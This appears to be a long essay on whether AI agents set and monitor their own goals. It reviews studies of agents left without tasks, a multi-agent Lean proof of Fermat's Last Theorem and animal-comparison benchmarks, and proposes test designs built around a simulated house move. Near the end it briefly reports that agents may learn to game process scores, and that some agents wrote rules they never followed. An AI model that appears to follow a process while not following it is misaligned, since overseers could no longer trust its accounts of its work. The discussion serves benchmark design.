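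The compiler project still had one goal and a natural end. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) built a loop with no end state. The agent's output from one cycle became its input for the next, and a database stored its memories throughout. Szeider gave these agents no task, so their behaviour is mainly evidence about where an agent's goals come from.

### Goals that come from somewhere else

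Even if an agent can manage a list, one could object that the list is not its own. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, write that people mostly set the goals of present AI systems, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. For example, a passenger chooses where a driverless taxi goes, and the taxi works out how to get there. People and other animals also revise their final goals, which Chai and Railton think helps them adapt, since built-in behaviour works well only while circumstances stay much the same.

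Some researchers define autonomy partly by internal motives. According to Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), Reece Keller defines it as the capacity to act on internal states as well as external ones, and to switch between them. A monkey that presses a lever for juice responds to an external reward, whereas a baby at play gets no reward from anyone. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (2025) draws a similar contrast between animals and typical artificial agents, which pursue objectives that someone defined in advance. The artificial zebrafish in that paper do have an intrinsic motivation, even though the researchers built it in.

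Animals also have several needs at once, and according to The Transmitter's essay about the mouse, agency depends on balancing them. Stanford's *Survival drives* (2023) describes a study of brain activity in mice that were both hungry and thirsty and had to choose between food and water. The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* covers research on how hunger competes with thirst, pain and fear.

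The strength of a need also affects behavior. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet it is more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, Suri uses this example to argue that motivated action doesn't depend on rich conscious feelings, so machines could have motivation without them. Suri thinks today's AI systems can carry out actions but don't really regulate them to suit the situation.

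Tests can measure an agent's ability to balance demands, whether or not the demands are its own. The television scheduler on CoworkerBench has to weigh an advertiser's request against a contract, and the football manager on FM-Bench has to weigh this season's trophies against the club's finances. Competent managers can do this, so an agent that does it badly lacks something they have. An agent that balances demands well has at least part of what the mouse has.

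A mouse doesn't choose to be hungry any more than an AI agent chooses its instructions, since hunger is a product of evolution. But the mouse has a stake in the outcome, because it will starve if it doesn't eat. The run of an agent operating a vending machine also ends early if the agent fails to pay its fees, but as far as anyone can tell, the balance matters to the agent only because it was instructed to make a profit.

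### Dung's five dimensions

Dung proposes to stop asking whether a system is an agent and to describe it along five dimensions instead.

| Dimension | Minimum requirement | Dung's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks certain states in many different situations | All living things; a chess program |
| Autonomy | Starts acting without someone's prompt | All animals; a game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning |
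| Efficacy | Affects the world without someone else stepping in | All animals; goal-directed robots |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | Scrub-jays; systems trained by reinforcement learning |
| Intentionality | Acts for reasons | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

The objection about assigned goals concerns autonomy. Dung considers a system highly autonomous only if it learns about the world and can develop new goals that its designer did not deliberately give it. A cat qualifies because it acquires new preferences during its life.

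Every dimension presupposes some goal-directedness, but otherwise a system can in principle score high on one and low on another, so low autonomy is not evidence of poor planning. Dung also allows that one system can have more agency than another overall, but only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A mouse starts its own activities and an AI agent of late 2026 can plan a week of programming, so by that rule neither has more agency than the other.

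A harness can change how this scheme classifies a system. Dung observed that language models without additions lack efficacy, since they only produce text, and that ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. Tools let a model book a van or delete a file, which gives it efficacy. An agent run by an hourly timer is harder to classify, because it acts without a person's prompt but the software still starts each round.

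### Goals and the observer

Dung takes a minimal definition of a goal from Dennett. On this definition, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps to predict, understand or control what it does. A chess program clearly has goals in this sense. So when Dennett denied in 2019 that machines had goals *of their own*, he must have been requiring more of them than behaving as if they had goals.

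Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that even the minimal idea of goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They examine a measure that counts a mouse in a maze as directed towards cheese to the extent that assuming it is trying to get the cheese predicts its moves. Without the cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random does exactly as well as one that is looking for cheese. The measure can exclude this case with a rule that a system cannot be directed towards something it has no influence over. But if a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will end up in it whichever way it turns, then whether the mouse influences that outcome depends on how the observer sets up the model.

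Describing the goal is also difficult. A mouse that walks through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the same walk fits all three. With a second mouse, each also has to interpret the other's behavior. If one sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out as the number of possible decisions grows. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well an observer's model fits the system.

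Their examples justify caution about exact scores, but they don't make every attribution equally good. An experimenter can swap the cheese for bread and see whether the mouse still comes, just as closing the council's website shows whether someone wants a permit or is only following a list. Dung holds that the patterns in behaviour are objective, even though an observer has to think in terms of goals to see them. In any case, the argument starts with a mouse, so if it weakens the attribution of goals, it does so for animals and machines alike.

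### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider ran six models from 2025 without an assigned task, three times each, for ten cycles per run. The prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agents could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
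|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one of the o3 runs, the agent took a project nobody had asked for through several stages, each depending on the one before. It began by reviewing what it knew about how ants find routes. Ants leave scent trails that attract other ants, and the agent thought of adding a "negative" scent to repel them from bad routes. It wrote an algorithm based on this idea, analysed a small mathematical example, planned an experiment and wrote the code. It could not run the code, so in the last cycle it traced the program by hand and found four bugs.

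In one of the Gemini runs, the agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes about itself. The agent then changed the experiment so that it had to predict only the type of action, which was easier.

The prompt also described these agents as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them they must choose what to explore. A template asked for a reflection and a plan after every cycle. An agent that obeyed this prompt would therefore pick a topic and make plans. The loop also restarted the agent each time it stopped, so it could not stay idle.

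The consistency of some models may also be partly due to low temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. Szeider set it at 0.2 or lower for all six models, so three runs from the same prompt were likely to begin alike. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, since Grok 4 ran at zero and still produced three different patterns.

Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and built-in biases. They do show that an agent without a task can choose a project and stay with it for ten cycles, which is evidence against the idea that a language model needs a person to supply every goal. But the agents received their full history each time, so keeping track of a goal was easy, and they had nothing like hunger to force them to put the project aside. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent would defend a goal it had chosen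 against a more urgent demand, as the mouse does when it goes hungry to avoid the cat.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

A large project makes it easier to see how people, models and software divide an agenda. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had expected this to take years, but the agents finished in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines.

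People set the final goal. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that a small team started the run. People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally suggested priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", according to Anthropic's main account.

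The agents split up the work, writing and proving about 30,300 smaller theorems, nearly all of which ended up in the final proof. Before an agent started proving a statement, others usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones. The overall route came from published mathematics, so the agents did not have to discover it.

In several early attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. In separate Anthropic experiments with groups of agents, coordination also became much harder when the agents depended on one another's work. The project succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab where Peng and one of those collaborators work, says that people and AI agents can use the platform to work on the same project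 in parallel.

Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof relies on. An agent can query the graph for unproved statements that are ready to work on. Once all the smaller statements are proved, the platform marks the larger one as proved too. The graph took over much of what the mover does on 20 June, when some tasks have to wait for others. Anthropic says the graph was particularly helpful against "memory degradation" and in letting agents work in parallel.

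But the graph didn't decide which of the available statements mattered most, or whether a statement was worth proving in its present form. The timeline contains examples of agents handling such decisions:

- On day 5, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem. They finished it that evening, so their estimates were poor, but they had revised the plan during the afternoon.
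- On day 9, an agent found an attractive method for one lemma, saw that it needed a result that nobody had proved yet, and returned to its original plan.
- Later that day, the agents found that a statement was false as written, corrected it, and completed the whole branch that depended on it less than three hours later.
- On day 10, an agent set aside a statement that would have taken too long and replaced it with an easier one that served the same purpose.

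In these cases, the agents returned to a goal, dropped one and changed one when the facts changed. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they show that the agents could do these things but not how often they failed to. The agents also avoided the common mistake of declaring success too early. When the platform marked the theorem as proved on the night of 17 August, one agent told the team that it was still "pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning.

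### The same theorem without Prove2Me

In November, Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

| Part of the work | August | November |
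|---|---|---|
| Final goal | People | People |
| Intermediate statements | Agents wrote about 30,300 | People supplied 59 milestones, and the lead agent's job was to divide up the work |
| Priorities | Agents, with occasional suggestions from people | A lead agent directing 999 helpers |
| Record of open work | Prove2Me's graph | A general-purpose database and a shared code repository |

The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record what they had finished. The database had no built-in record of which theorems depended on which, so the agents had to organise that information themselves. This is evidence against the strongest version of the harness objection, that the specialised software did the monitoring.

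The comparison is imperfect because the November agents were newer, far more numerous and had more help at the start. Besides the milestones, they had a one-sentence sketch of the proof, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the August run. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left, about one every hour and a half, each with encouragement to keep going. Martin doesn't report a run without the reminders, so it's unclear whether they mattered. The project also never tested whether the agents could coordinate without a shared record, which a thousand mathematicians would need too.

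Lean made the agenda unusually easy to manage because a computer can check whether a proof is finished. Someone moving house can't use a computer to check whether the landlord is satisfied.

### Ability and motivation

The harness objection is about which part of a system has the ability to remember, notice and decide, and researchers can find out by changing one part at a time. The program deserves some of the credit for monitoring if it detects that the agent is stuck or signals what is ready, but most of the credit belongs to the model if the program only stores what the model writes. Either way, a user who delegates a house move gets the combined ability of the model and the program.

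The objection about assigned goals is mainly about motivation. An accountant can keep track of a client's deadlines without caring about the client's business, and we would still say the accountant has an agenda, even though the client set it. The Fermat agents likewise pursued an assigned goal through thousands of intermediate goals. Abandoning an assignment doesn't show that an agent has goals of its own, since a model left to itself may follow habits from training, and much goal drift may come from copying what is already in the context.

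Part of this objection is about ability, because it claims that AI systems can't revise a final goal or choose a worthwhile one. For example, a client may want an accountant to point out that the business should close. An agent with motives could still fail to do this through poor judgment, and an agent without them could do it by working out what the client would want on reflection. Evidence about whether AI systems have hunger, curiosity or a stake in survival therefore would not settle whether they have this ability.

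## Designing a test that would reveal the gap

An agent that misses a tax deadline may have lost track of the return or filled in the form wrongly, and a single score doesn't show which. A useful test therefore has several versions, chosen so that a missing ability and an ordinary mistake would produce different scores.

### What each missing ability predicts

| Missing ability | Where scores should drop | What should restore them | What ordinary step errors would give |
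|---|---|---|---|
| Setting intermediate goals | Tasks that first lead away from the goal | Naming the intermediate goal | Equal scores on direct and roundabout tasks with the same number of steps |
| Monitoring an agenda | Several open tasks, when nothing announces the next one | A reminder at the right moment | The score that the separate tasks predict, with or without reminders |
| Following a strategy | Choices whose best answer depends on how much time is left | A policy supplied in advance | Similar mistakes in short and long runs |

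To test for intermediate goals, a researcher can build two tasks of ten steps each. In one, every step brings the agent visibly closer to the goal. In the other, the agent has to get into a locked flat, but must first walk away from it to fetch a key from a neighbour. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right should complete each task about 90% of the time. An agent that can't set intermediate goals should do just as well on the direct task, but fail the roundabout one most of the time until someone tells it to get the key. The researcher also has to check that the agent knows who has the key, because without that knowledge it could fail even if it can set intermediate goals.

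To test strategy, the researcher can vary the length of the run. Suppose a simulated shop can buy a freezer that costs £600 and saves £100 a month. The freezer is worth buying at the start of a 12-month run, but not at the start of a three-month run. An agent that ignores the future will make the same choice in both, while a careless one will sometimes choose wrongly in either. A single choice like this tests little more than arithmetic, so a real test of strategy needs dozens of them, with enough surprises in between that a list of steps written in advance couldn't cover them all.

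### Five tasks in one house move

Agenda monitoring is harder to isolate, because an agent can lose track of a task only if it has something else to do. The design below shows one way to do it, using invented numbers.

An agent spends two simulated weeks on a house move. It has to book a van, get a parking permit, change an address, prepare for the landlord's inspection and file a tax return. It succeeds at each task 95% of the time when given that task alone. If its errors are independent, it should complete all five in 0.95^5, or 77%, of runs, but it does so in 50%.

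| Version | Prediction from step errors | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| All five tasks at once | 77% | 50% |
| All five, with a reminder when each is due | 77% | 75% |
| All five, with messages at the same times that say only "Please continue" | 77% | 51% |
| All five, assigned one at a time, with the same emails and files in view | 77% | 76% |

The reminders repeat only what the agent has already read, so they give it no new information or skill. If they restore the score to 75%, the agent could already do the tasks but was failing to start or resume them. The empty messages test whether the extra turns alone cause the improvement. The last version tests whether the extra material alone lowers the score.

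The conclusion hardly depends on the errors being independent. If each of the five tasks still failed in only 5% of runs, at most 5 × 5%, or 25%, of runs would include a failure, even if no two tasks failed in the same run. The agent would still complete all five tasks in at least 75% of runs. A score of 50% therefore means that at least some tasks fail more often when run together than when run alone.

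The test needs many runs. With only ten, an agent that made only ordinary errors would complete five or fewer about once in 19 tests. With 200 runs, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points. The prediction needs even more data, because raising a number to the fifth power magnifies any error in it. If the 95% came from 20 attempts at each task, the predicted score could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 89%. With 200 attempts at each, the range narrows to between 71% and 82%.

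Varying the timing of the reminders can show more exactly why the agent fails. If a list every morning restores the score, the agent was losing track of its tasks. If only a reminder at the right moment helps, it was failing to notice that the moment had come. A researcher can also copy the agent halfway through a run and ask the copy what remains to be done. The original continues without seeing the question, so it gets no hint.

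### An interruption, a changed fact and a silent deadline

The basic design mainly tests whether the agent starts each task on time. Three added events test the other parts of agenda monitoring. Each event needs a version with a cue, a version without one, and a version in which the agent should keep its plans unchanged.

| Event | With a cue | Without a cue | No action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
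| The landlord phones while the agent is changing the address | The half-finished form is still open after the call | The form has closed and saved itself as a draft | The landlord mentions that the address has already been updated |
| The van is postponed from Saturday to Monday | The email adds that the permit is for Saturday | The email gives only the new day | The van still comes on Saturday, with a different driver |
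| The tax return falls due | A calendar alert appears that morning | The date appears only in a letter from the week before | A later letter extends the deadline |

Changing the permit adds a sixth task, so the success rate expected from step errors is now 0.95^6, or about 74%. If the agent scored 72% with the cue and 35% without it (again, invented numbers), it would be able to change a permit but often fail to notice that it needed changing.

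The last column detects agents that react to everything. An agent that applied for a new permit after every email from the removal firm would earn full marks in the first two columns, but it would be managing the house move poorly. Something similar happened on PM-Bench, where telling agents to check more often led to many more mistimed actions.

### A robot that can open the drawer

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. AI models control a robot arm on wheels in a simulated kitchen and have to find hidden objects, read labels under mugs or work out which table leg is short. The robot presses a button when the model judges that the task is finished. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, completed 23.8% of the tasks.

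The researchers also tested three other models on eight of the necessary skills separately, giving them any information the robot would normally have to discover. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80% of these tests but completed only 23.2% of the full tasks. If a task required six skills and each succeeded 80% of the time, all six would succeed only 26% of the time (*0.8^6*). The two scores alone therefore don't show that the model lacks anything besides reliable skills.

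The stronger evidence comes from tracing each failure to the first mistake the agent never repaired. Failed movements accounted for only 19% to 23% of the failures, depending on the model. In 38% to 41%, the agent never obtained the information it needed, often because it never opened a cupboard it had seen several times. In another 25% to 34%, it had the information but made the wrong decision or none. Some of these cases look like the agent lost track of its agenda, as when it sees an object it needs and never goes back for it. Others are errors of reading or judgment, such as misreading a label.

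Testing skills separately can also give misleading results. GPT-6 Astra opened a drawer or cupboard in 50% of the separate tests but opened 90% of those it tried during full tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have got used to the controls by then. In the house move, the agent should practise with the calendar and the council's website before anyone measures its success on single tasks. Otherwise, the prediction for all five will be too low and could hide a real gap.

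In one of the ten tasks, a robot has to open a box locked by a chain of sliding bolts, which must be moved in the right order. In one version the bolts are visible, and in the other a cover hides how they block one another, so the model has to learn the order by trying. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94% to 37% when the cover was on, while GPT-6 Astra's stayed at about 95%. Because the bolts were the same in both versions, the fall must come from the hidden information. About half of Claude Opus 5.5's failures included pulling the same blocked bolt at least three times.

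### Clever Hans and the five-lock box

Psychologists who study animals have spent more than a century working out how to interpret success or failure on a test. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recommends their methods to people who test AI. The best-known warning is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues its owner gave unknowingly.

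AI benchmarks can contain such cues too. ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household chores, such as finding a bowl, cleaning it and putting it in a cabinet. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) presents a simple script that searches places in a fixed order, starting with those where the object appeared most often in the training games. At each place, it checks only whether the object is there. The script solved all 134 games in the test set, while the benchmark's own expert program solved 90.3%.

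The script doesn't need to read the description of the room. At every step, the game gives trained agents a list of permitted actions, and "take bowl" appears only if the bowl is present. The list cues the agent, as Hans's owner cued him. A small trained model that normally solved 91.8% of the games still solved 74.6% when Chen and Chen deleted every description. When they also added false entries to the list, it solved 23.9%. Models may fail such altered games partly because their training included nothing similar, but the script alone shows that a high score on ALFWorld requires very little monitoring.

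The simplest guard against this is to run a script like theirs on any new test. Lind similarly recommends comparing the results of animal research with those of good models of associative learning. In the house move, a program that did every task on the first day and never checked the inbox again should score badly, and if it doesn't, the test doesn't require an agenda.

A second control is the transfer trial, in which the experimenter changes a problem the animal has already solved. In *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem* (Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern, 2013), ten Goffin's cockatoos faced a box with a cashew behind a window and five different locks, each blocking the next. One bird, Pipin, opened it without help in less than 100 minutes. Five others opened it after watching another bird or practising with fewer locks.

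These six birds might have learned a routine, so the researchers removed a lock, which made every lock before it irrelevant. A bird following the routine would still have started at the beginning, but the birds usually went first to the lock that now mattered. When the researchers also rearranged the locks, the birds chose the right one more often than chance in only three of five arrangements. When the researchers cut out the middle of a screw so that it no longer blocked anything, the birds ignored it but then touched the wrong lock. In these trials, the experimenter sat behind the birds and wore mirrored sunglasses to avoid cueing them, the mistake made with Hans.

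The house move can use the same changes. If the new building has a loading bay, an agent that understands why it wanted a permit will no longer apply for one, while an agent following a typical moving guide still will. The same problem can also be given a new setting, such as moving a museum's collection under invented regulations, much as the disguised Blocksworld problems kept the rules and changed the words.

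A failed transfer trial does not prove that an ability is absent. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* describes a capuchin monkey that could get food past a trap but failed when the experimenters turned the trap around, and four species of great ape that did not transfer a solution from one trap to a similar one. If a failed transfer showed that an AI model has no goals, it would show the same about those apes.

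Tests can also underestimate a subject's abilities. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object that an experimenter moved inside a container, until researchers realised that the container was distracting them. Voudouris and colleagues compare this with language models' trouble adding long numbers, much of which comes from the way the models split numbers into tokens. Similarly, an agent that misses a deadline because it misread the date format may still be able to monitor an agenda, and it would miss the deadline even in the version with a calendar alert.

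### The Animal-AI testbed

The Animal-AI testbed is the most direct attempt to give machines and animals the same tests. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced it partly because AI researchers usually tested systems on tasks very similar to their training tasks. The agent is a ball in a simulated three-dimensional arena, where it collects green and yellow spheres and avoids red ones. The 900 tasks are based on experiments with animals and range from fetching visible food to remembering hidden food and using tools.

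More than 60 teams entered a competition without knowing the tasks in advance. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best entries did much worse than a child in most of the ten categories. The exceptions were fetching food, judging quantities and keeping an internal model of the surroundings.

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to give these tests to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each attempted 40 of the tasks three times. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 had already played the same 40 tasks. The models completed some of the easiest tasks but hardly any of the hard ones, and the children did better at every level of difficulty.

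The models had several handicaps. They steered by writing commands such as "turn 180 degrees" and saw one picture after each command, so they could turn straight past the food without seeing it. They often narrowly missed a sphere they were heading for. They could write at most 30 sets of commands per task, and they started each task afresh, whereas the children could learn as they went along. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2024 it tested physical common sense, so an agent could fail it and still be good at keeping track of a task such as a tax return.

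*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) recreates nine classic experiments on rats and mice as maps made of text characters. The model isn't told the goal and has to discover it from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with roughly 78.9% for rodents.

The most relevant of the nine tasks is the radial arm maze. Four of its eight arms contain food, and the animal has to collect all of it without revisiting an arm, so it has to keep track of what it has done. Claude Opus 4.7 solved this maze every time, compared with about 70% of the time for rodents and 10% for the best of the smaller open models. In another task, the animal has to move to a different compartment when a signal warns of a shock. Most of the leading models managed this in 10% to 40% of trials, compared with about 70% for rats.

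The comparison between models and rodents is rough. Each leading model had ten trials per task in each of three views of the maze, and its overall score uses its best view for each task. Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published learning curves, which measure different things after days of training. In one maze, a mouse has to find a platform under water, but the text map marks the platform with a visible symbol.

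### Text favours machines and bodies favour animals

That platform illustrates a general problem. Whoever turns an experiment into text completes part of the task for the machine by separating the objects from the background, naming them and leaving out whatever doesn't matter. A mouse in a water tank has to do all of this itself while swimming. Language models have also had far more practice with text than with anything else.

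Bodily tasks have the opposite bias. Evolution and a lifetime of practice have given a mouse good control of its legs, so nearly all of its failures in a maze can come from choosing the wrong way. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), language models that directly controlled a simulated robot arm completed between 0% and 5.5% of simple kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, even though they knew the goal. With a cursor that it could move over the camera image to read off distances, one model raised its success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Models did far better still when they supervised a separate program trained to move the arm.

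Speed is another obstacle. The researchers estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, but the models make fewer than one every two seconds. They paused the simulation between decisions, so their results are a best case.

No single task is equally fair to a rat and a language model. It's fairer to give each a task that suits it and measure how much its performance drops as the agenda grows. A rat could have one errand in a maze and then three, and a language model agent could have one errand in an inbox and then three. If the rat's success rate falls slightly and the agent's collapses, the agent has more trouble with agendas, whatever their scores on a single errand.

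### Keeping the test valid

A published test ends up in training data, and a good score may then reflect memory. Claude Fable 5.2's memory of Vending-Bench is one example. Researchers can reduce this risk by generating new scenarios for each round and keeping some private. Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game for their study so they could compare it with familiar exercises such as balancing a pendulum.

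Saturation is easier to avoid in a test of agendas than in most benchmarks, because the researcher can keep adding tasks. If an agent handles five almost perfectly, the researcher can give it ten and then 20, and report the number at which it completes half of the runs. The test still needs enough difficult cases. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about eight or 20 hours.

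The choice of harness can affect a score as much as the choice of model. On CheeseBench, one small model scored anywhere from 20% to 57% depending on settings such as how much history it saw and how many moves it made at a time, though each figure comes from few trials. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses and a third in two, and found a smaller effect. The best of three attempts hardly changed, but one model's average rose noticeably, so the harness mostly affected how consistent the model was. A test of agendas should use the same harness for every version and then repeat the comparison in a second harness, because a harness with a built-in task list supplies some of the reminders the test is supposed to withhold.

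Inconsistent models are hard to rank from only a few runs. Li and colleagues tested seven models on long research tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 when they averaged three attempts, but only 0.122 when they took the best of the three. A company that reports only its best run hides inconsistency, the weakness that matters most to someone who has only one attempt at a task, such as moving house.

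Human baselines are often weak because they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. A simulated fortnight can be much shorter because it can skip the nights. Human participants should practise with the software first, then take the test both with and without reminders. Most people miss some deadlines without reminders, so the agent has a special problem only if removing them hurts its performance more than it hurts theirs.

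### Scoring the process as well as the outcome

A pass-or-fail score, such as ORGWorld's, leaves out how the agent got its result. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another. A robot arm moved the parts on o1's instructions. The model solved 80% of the trials whether it saw photographs or received an exact description of the parts. But it reached that level after 11 moves with photographs and after 15 with the exact description, even though the photographs often led it to misread what had happened.

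To find out why, they gave GPT-4o a simulated version and sometimes told it the opposite of what its last move had done. Its success rate was 23% with accurate reports and nearly tripled when 40% of the reports were false. The false reports seem to have helped by breaking loops in which the model kept repeating the same few moves. Someone who saw only the success rates might think that the model reasoned better with bad information.

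In the house move, process scoring means finding where each failed task went wrong. The agent may never have recorded the tax return, or recorded it but never checked the list, or checked the list but done nothing, or filed the return with a mistake. Only the last is an ordinary step error. A program can detect most of these failures from the files the agent opened and changed, without interpreting its written reasoning.

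In their research tasks, Li and colleagues gave separate scores for choosing good directions, making changes that work, and responding to setbacks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same final score (0.663 and 0.652), but GPT-5.5 scored higher for making changes that work (0.958 against 0.889), and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher for responding to setbacks (0.920 against 0.858).

That second advantage is misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted an average of only 2.5 rounds of changes for evaluation, compared with about ten for GPT-5.5, so it had fewer chances to make anything worse. When a change did lower its score, it earned 32% of the available credit for recovering, while GPT-5.5 earned 61%. Similarly, an agent that is never interrupted will never fail to resume interrupted work. Every process score therefore needs a count of how often the agent had the chance to fail.

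A process score can also penalise a good method that the designers didn't expect. Three of the cockatoos pushed some of the locks just far enough to free the next one, instead of removing them. An observer who gave a point for each lock removed would have marked these birds down for finding a quicker way to the nut. Similarly, an agent might have no to-do list because it deals with each email too promptly to need one.

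Developers may also train their models to do well on whatever the test rewards. If it gives credit for keeping a list, agents will learn to keep lists, but they may not use them. Some agents on YC-Bench wrote excellent rules that they didn't follow. It is safest to judge whether the agent passed by the state of the move on 30 June, and to use the record of the process only to explain failures.
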